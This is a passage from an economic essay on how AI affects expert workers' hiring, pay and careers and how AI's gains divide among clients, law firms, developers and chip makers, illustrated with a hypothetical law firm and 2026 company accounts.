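*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, measures how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. It then uses the government's monthly household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose jobs show no such use. It finds no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed workers since late 2022. But among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a job in an exposed occupation had fallen by about 14 percent, a result only just distinguishable from chance. The survey covers few young people in any one occupation,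 and it classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job don't count as exposed.

These three studies use different records and comparisons, and all find fewer young people starting exposed jobs. A duty on employers could reach young people who miss out on these jobs only if firms paid collectively, for example through a levy that funds junior posts. A duty on the state can cover them directly if its benefits don't require a previous job.

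### Falling pay and fewer commissions

An expert can also keep her job and lose income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, those in more exposed jobs got slightly smaller pay rises, but the gap is small compared with the fall in young people's employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid expert work, so any cuts to them would not appear in these figures.

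Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, find nearly the opposite. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. In occupations with heavy use, real wage growth fell 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable loss of employment. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect. The method assumes that occupations with heavy and light use would have followed parallel trends without AI, but the payroll data show that the most and least exposed occupations were already diverging. The study also pools all ages, which could hide a fall in hiring only among the young.

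On either account, most experts' salaries have held up so far. If salaries start to fall while experts keep their jobs, employers' duties on dismissal won't apply. Wage insurance, which helped displaced Americans return to work sooner, wouldn't apply either, since it pays only people who have changed jobs.

Freelancers have lost more than employees, because clients can stop buying their work without dismissing anyone. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on the platform Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing, with freelancers in less affected fields. After ChatGPT's release, the first group got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a strong record gave no protection and some of the best freelancers lost the most. Demirci,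 Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements on a large platform for work that AI could automate had fallen by 21 percent relative to those for work that depends on manual skills.

Both studies cover only the first months after early systems appeared, and neither shows whether freelancers found clients elsewhere. The result for the best freelancers conflicts with the payroll evidence that experience protects people. One explanation is that clients buy a finished translation from a freelancer, while an experienced employee also knows the firm's customers and habits. A client who commissions one translation a year owes the translator very little. The state could do more, since ordinary American unemployment insurance excludes the self-employed.

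### What else could explain the fall in hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Interest rates seem to explain little of this gap, although they rose sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing costs more. Allowing for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to be less exposed to AI.

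The pandemic explains more of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs. By mid-2020, their employment in these jobs, relative to the least exposed, was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so about 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and about 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

Remote work makes it harder to train beginners, and jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home. Controlling for remote work in the payroll data still leaves a gap of about 15 points. But Lambert and Schindler (2026), using job advertisements and online career profiles, find that remote work explains much more of the pattern.

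Education makes the biggest difference: the gap halves to 9 points once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may face a separate problem, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, or AI may be replacing what they learned, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't distinguish these explanations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, since the gap is widest in the states that use AI most, but nobody knows how much.

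If economists with millions of pay records can't isolate AI's effect, a tribunal is unlikely to do so for one applicant rejected by a law firm. That is another reason to help everyone who loses work, whatever the cause. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify withholding help now.

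### What a lost job costs over a career

The classic study of displaced workers is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan. It used Pennsylvania's records for 1974 to 1986 to compare people who left sharply shrinking firms with similar people who stayed employed. All of them had spent at least six years in the same job. Looking at shrinking firms matters because a firm that dismisses one person may be choosing its weakest worker. The displaced workers' earnings started to slip about three years before they lost their jobs, then fell steeply, and were still about 25 percent lower more than five years afterwards.

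Couch and Placzek (2010) repeated the exercise in Connecticut, where the economy was healthier, and found losses of 15 percent or less after six years. Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up the losses of American men over 20 years, counting later years for less. The men had at least three years in the job, and their firms had at least 50 staff. They lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if they were displaced when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Applied to the law firm, those averages give:

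| | Unemployment below 6 percent | Unemployment above 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for one reviewer | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| Loss for all eight | $1,120,000 | $2,240,000 |
| Months of the firm's savings needed to cover it | 27 | 54 |
| Share that ten months' severance would cover | 60% | 30% |

On the same accounting, a reviewer who stayed at $75,000 for 20 years would lose about $310,000, so the hypothetical case is worse than the average real one. The firm could afford the loss in either column if it kept its savings long enough, but it may pass them on to clients within a year or two, and it may not exist in 20 years. Severance is therefore a reasonable way to cover the first year or so, while public insurance is better suited to the slow loss after that.

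Most of this evidence concerns ordinary layoffs, and the Pennsylvania workers lived through the industrial decline of the early 1980s. Professionals may fare better because they usually have savings and skills that more than one employer wants. But they could also fare worse, because Huckfeldt (2022) finds that the lasting losses fall mainly on people who have to move to a lower-paid occupation, and AI may push experts out of their whole occupation at once. Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. In their account, which also fits displaced translators, new jobs in a person's old occupation demand skills she lacks, so she moves to worse-paid work that still uses the skills she has.

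Early evidence on AI suggests that age will matter too. Goldman finds that AI layoffs hurt workers aged 35 and over the most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Five weeks' pay is about $9,600 for a reviewer. This is consistent with the payroll study, which shows that few experienced people lose their jobs, since the loss can still be costly for those who do.

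Governments can change these costs. Bertheau and colleagues (2023) used the same method in seven European countries and found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them found new work. The comparison doesn't show which policies made the difference, but it suggests that employers aren't the only ones who can prevent the damage.

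Graduates who start their careers badly also earn less for years. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* puts unemployment among recent American graduates above 5 percent and higher than in the workforce as a whole, a pattern not seen for more than three decades. About 40 percent of recent graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, though that share has been high for a long time. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) followed Canadian men who left college during recessions. The men earned about 9 percent less at first and took about ten years to catch up, losing nearly half a year's pay in total.

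Those Canadians recovered by moving to better employers as the economy improved. A law graduate may not be able to do that if every firm has stopped hiring juniors, so her loss could be larger. Only the state is likely to compensate her for any of it.

### Health, status and purpose

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania's job records to death records for men with long service. In the year after they lost their jobs, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and 20 years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. A man displaced at 40 could expect to live one to one and a half years less. These men mostly lost industrial jobs in a poor labour market, and lawyers with savings would probably fare better. The extra deaths were most common among men who lost the most income, so paying displaced workers more should prevent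 some of the harm. Many American employers also provide health insurance, and it would be sensible to require firms to continue it for a year after dismissal.

Replacing lost income doesn't make up for everything people lose with a job. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) tracked the same German men before and after they became unemployed, and found that their life satisfaction fell far more than the lost income could explain. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. This suggests that part of the harm came from being expected to have a job. It supports the dockers' solution of early retirement for older experts, and counts against benefits that require a 62-year-old translator to keep applying for jobs that no longer exist.

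People may lose less status when their whole profession loses its work together. Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt British men less in regions where more people were unemployed, presumably because it carried less shame. But losing work together may do more harm to people's sense of purpose. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many books from the library as before.

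There is little comparable evidence on professionals displaced by AI. Most of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey said they felt less motivated, though they still had their jobs. Some of the harm may therefore come before any job loss, when severance and benefits don't apply.

If work itself is part of what people lose, the best remedy is another job worth doing. An employer's duty to look for a transfer is therefore more valuable than its cash cost suggests, but an employer can offer another job only if it has other work. The state can provide jobs on a larger scale. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. That would give the law graduate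 a first job, though not in the profession she trained for, and a displaced patent lawyer might not accept such a job as a replacement for her own.

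## Who captures the gains

A government that wanted to pay for Sperling's public jobs with AI's gains would first have to find out who receives those gains. Five groups can share them: the clients who buy expert work, the deployers who sell it, the workers who keep their jobs, the AI developers, and the suppliers of chips and computing. At the law firm, the gains come to $600,000 a year, and how they are divided depends mostly on which sellers face competition.

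### Rival models and rival law firms

Suppose the firm still charges its old fees. It keeps $500,000 and the developer gets $100,000. Then rival developers release equally good systems, and the licence falls from $300,000 to the $200,000 cost of computing. The firm saves another $100,000 and the developer makes no profit.

Now suppose the licence stays at $300,000, but other law firms buy the same system and cut their fees by everything they save. The firm has to match them or lose its clients, so it ends up no richer than before it bought the system. The table gives the yearly changes in thousands of dollars.

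| | Old fees, $300,000 licence | Rival models | Rival law firms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 0 | 0 | +500 | +600 |
| The law firm | +500 | +600 | 0 | 0 |
| The two remaining reviewers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer, after paying for computing | +100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Suppliers of computing | +200 | +200 | +200 | +200 |
| The eight displaced reviewers | −800 | −800 | −800 | −800 |

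Competition among developers helps clients only if law firms compete too. These clients are mostly companies, since few individuals have lawsuits with enough documents to keep ten reviewers busy. The companies may use their savings to lower prices or pay shareholders, so a benefit to clients means less here than it does for a tenant who gets cheap advice on an eviction notice.

The licence probably can't stay at $200,000 for long. A developer that charges only enough to cover its computing costs has no money left for research, so it needs either investors who will cover its losses or a price somewhat above cost.

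### Pay, profits and labour's share

The two reviewers who stay might bargain for a raise, since the firm needs someone who can catch the system's mistakes. But the evidence that AI makes people more productive is much stronger than the evidence that they get paid more as a result. Two studies found that AI improved people's work, but their results don't show who kept the money. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals, which Marciniak summarises, ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18 percent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with AI help.

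Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied pay directly by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time, and only 3 to 7 percent of that gain reached their pay. If the two reviewers received 5 percent of the law firm's gains, they would get $15,000 each. The Danish data end in 2024, when the tools were far weaker, and stronger tools could make the remaining workers more valuable or easier to replace.

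Firms seem to do better than their staff. Babina and colleagues, whose work Marciniak also summarizes, found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, though the gains went mainly to firms that were already large. Their data predate ChatGPT, and firms used much of that AI to develop new products, so the growth in employment may not carry over to a law firm that buys a system so it can employ fewer people.

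Labour's share, the part of an economy's income that goes to wages and benefits, was about 54 percent in the American nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025. That was down from above 60 percent in 2000 and the lowest since official records began in 1947. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), attribute much of it to sales moving towards large firms with small wage bills relative to their sales, rather than to the typical firm paying out a smaller share of its income. If Babina's pattern holds, AI could push labour's share down further in the same way, even if no firm cut pay.

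The labour share can also mislead. At the law firm, wages were the whole $1,000,000 cost of review before AI and are $200,000 after it. That $200,000 is 20 percent of what clients pay if the firm keeps its old fees, 40 percent if rival law firms force fees down, and 50 percent if developers compete as well, but the reviewers' wages are the same in all three cases. So although a low labour share is good evidence that owners are keeping the gains, a recovery in that share is poor evidence that displaced workers are doing better.

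### What the accounts show

Anthropic had to publish its finances to sell shares, and Nolan (2026) reports the figures from its amended filing in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Dina (2026) collects press reports of OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. NVIDIA, which makes most of the advanced chips that developers use, publishes its own finances.

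| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% | 20% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$0.6 billion | −$10.9 billion | +$77.5 billion |
| The same, per dollar of revenue | −3 cents | −$1.09 | +67 cents |

The columns are not fully comparable. OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure, which normally leaves out some costs, and Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar of revenue on its own adjusted measure. Anthropic also counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. NVIDIA's quarter ended in late October. These differences don't change the order. NVIDIA's net profit for the quarter, $65.3 billion, was more than twice the two developers' combined revenue, although most of NVIDIA's sales go to other companies.

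Computing explains most of the difference. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. About $5 billion of that went on capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. To avoid those prices, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments outside that total. Because suppliers are paid under contract and Anthropic's shareholders get what is left, the shareholders bear the loss first if customers want less AI than the company has planned for.

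OpenAI depends even more on one supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, drawing on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore probably received more from OpenAI that year than OpenAI received from all its customers. Microsoft also owned about a quarter of OpenAI.

By these figures, if half of the $200,000 for computing in the law firm example goes on NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA keeps about $67,000 of it as operating profit, bringing the total gains to $667,000. The developer gets more, $100,000, but still has to pay for research and staff out of that, while NVIDIA's $67,000 is what remains after those costs.

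### Rich shareholders, loss-making companies

On 2 November Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, and 17 days later investors valued it at well over a trillion dollars. Most of the loss, $21.9 billion, is an accounting entry for the increased value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so it becomes more valuable when the shares do. The company has to record that increase as a loss, though it pays out no cash.

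The operating losses are real, but a share is a claim on future profits, so today's losses matter to its value only as far as they affect those profits. A company might expect to lose $2 billion a year for three years and then earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return would pay about $70 billion for it today. If good news then doubles the expected profit to $20 billion a year, the company is worth about $145 billion. Its shares have roughly doubled in value while it is still losing money, and the owners can collect the gain by selling them.

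Anthropic's first day of trading followed this pattern. Its shares went on sale at $83 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors had bought 980 million shares, so they gained about $13.9 billion on paper that day, enough to pay 139,000 document reviewers for a year. ABC News valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower total for nearly the same share price, presumably because the two counted different numbers of shares.

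Those prices require very large profits. Mature companies often sell for around 20 times their yearly profit, so a value of $1.75 trillion corresponds to a profit of $87.5 billion a year. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. The research firm PitchBook (2026) found that an earlier valuation of $965 billion already assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

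Investors have misjudged new technology before. Marciniak recounts that American telephone and network companies raised their investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but the cables stayed in the ground and internet users benefited from them for years. A crash in AI would leave less behind, because chips become outdated much faster than cables.

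### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of their innovations innovators keep. He compared productivity growth in American business after the Second World War with the extra profits that came with it. According to *What a Bargain!* (2004), a Cafe Hayek blog post on the paper, he concluded that innovators captured 2.2 percent of the total surplus, meaning the value of innovations to society beyond what they cost to produce. Nearly all the rest reached customers through lower prices.

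Innovators' share is so small because it starts low and then shrinks. Nordhaus estimated that they keep about 7 percent of the value at first, then lose about a fifth of their remaining share to imitation each year. Out of every dollar of yearly benefit, the innovator gets 7 cents in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than one by the tenth, while the public still gets the full dollar of benefit each year.

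If the developer in the law-firm example kept 2.2 percent of the gains, it would make $13,200 a year from this customer. It actually receives $100,000, or 17 percent. This comparison overstates the developer's share, because Nordhaus counted only profits above an ordinary return, while the $100,000 has to cover research before the developer makes any profit.

Whether his estimate applies to AI matters a great deal for Anthropic's share price. If the company kept 2.2 percent of the value it created and earned $87.5 billion a year, its systems would have to create about $4 trillion of value a year, more than 3 percent of world output. So either its systems will create that much value, or Anthropic will keep a far bigger share than innovators have in the past, or its shares are overpriced. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the paper, raises the third possibility for the internet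 boom, suggesting that investors may have overestimated how much of an innovation's value its maker can keep.

There are reasons to expect AI developers to capture more than Nordhaus's 2.2 percent. His figure is an average, and some innovators did far better than others. His data also end in 2001, and De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimate that the average American markup rose from 21 percent over cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, though other economists dispute the size of the rise. Developers can keep their methods secret, and a rival needs a great deal of money to work them out.

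### Does AI tend to monopoly?

The price of any fixed level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 calculated that the cheapest model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, about 280 times less. Customers' bills have not fallen as much, because people move to better models and use them more. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and that revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

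Sellers of the newest models are cutting prices too. Anthropic says lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Dina attributes OpenAI's recent growth partly to aggressive price cuts.

Open-weight models keep up this pressure. Stanford's index found that the best closed model led the best open one by 8 percent on a popular comparison in early 2024 and by 1.7 percent a year later. By late 2026 the best open models, mostly Chinese, were some months behind. A lead of a few months is worth a lot for proving theorems or writing difficult software, where customers want the strongest system available, but little for document review once a system is good enough at it. The experts whose work is easiest to automate are therefore likely to lose it to systems that soon earn their developers very little. If the same review needed only a tenth as much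 computing, the gains would rise to $780,000, almost as much as the eight lose, and competition would leave most of the gains with the firm or its clients.

Market shares suggest that sales of access to language models are concentrated in a few companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in late 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent of what companies spent on direct access to these models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. American competition authorities add up the squares of all sellers' shares and call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,770. But the market leader has changed since 2023, when OpenAI had half of this market and Anthropic had 12 percent. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue first exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

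Economists disagree about where this leads. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) warns that AI is heading for a winner-take-all market because of the cost of training, the scarcity of good data and the competition for talent.

It adds that people like to use a single system for everything, which keeps better, specialised ones from finding customers. Marciniak observes that a company that owns a cloud business can reserve scarce chips and build its own model into software that customers already use. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts instead that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds both tendencies, since AI makes it cheaper to start a business but also favours large companies.

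How the gains are divided depends a good deal on how easily deployers can switch systems. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a deployer, such as a law firm, that adapts one developer's system and gets better at doing so with practice. A second developer then offers a rival system. If the deployer can apply what it has learned to the rival system, the first developer struggles to keep its customer. If the firm's staff have learned only the quirks of the first system, its developer can go on charging more.

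A monopoly would partly protect experts' pay by charging a high price, at customers' expense, as Lehr and Restrepo point out. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, the economy produces less under a monopoly, so there is less to share.

Both sides of this dispute argue mainly about models. Chips are a separate market, where NVIDIA's 75 percent gross margin shows little sign of competition so far. Models could become as cheap as electricity while NVIDIA stays extremely profitable.

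### Which division suits which view

People who defend owners because everyone benefits need Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the gains to hold for AI. If clients get nearly all the gains, the developer has been paid modestly for something very useful. Lasting monopoly profits would undermine that defence, and also Friedman's and Mill's, which assume open competition. They would matter much less to a follower of Nozick, who asks only how the developer came by its money.

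The claim that a firm owes its displaced staff a continuing share of the savings from AI depends on the firm still having those savings. Evidence that firms keep them for many years would make the claim much stronger.

If the gains spread thinly across millions of customers, only general taxes can collect them, which supports the view that society as a whole should insure displaced workers. A levy on developers would then bring in little, and so would a royalty for contributors, unless developers added it to their prices.

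Public ownership is most attractive if a few companies keep large profits, or if investors continue to believe they will. Based on the 2026 accounts, a fund that owned only AI developers would hold valuable shares in companies that earn almost nothing, and would miss the chip makers, which earn the profits. Sanders's bill covers both developers and chip makers.

Three AI developers could compete so hard that none makes a profit and still decide how most American lawyers' software treats a doubtful email. For people who care about control, the number of independent suppliers and the cost to a law firm of leaving one therefore matter more than profits.
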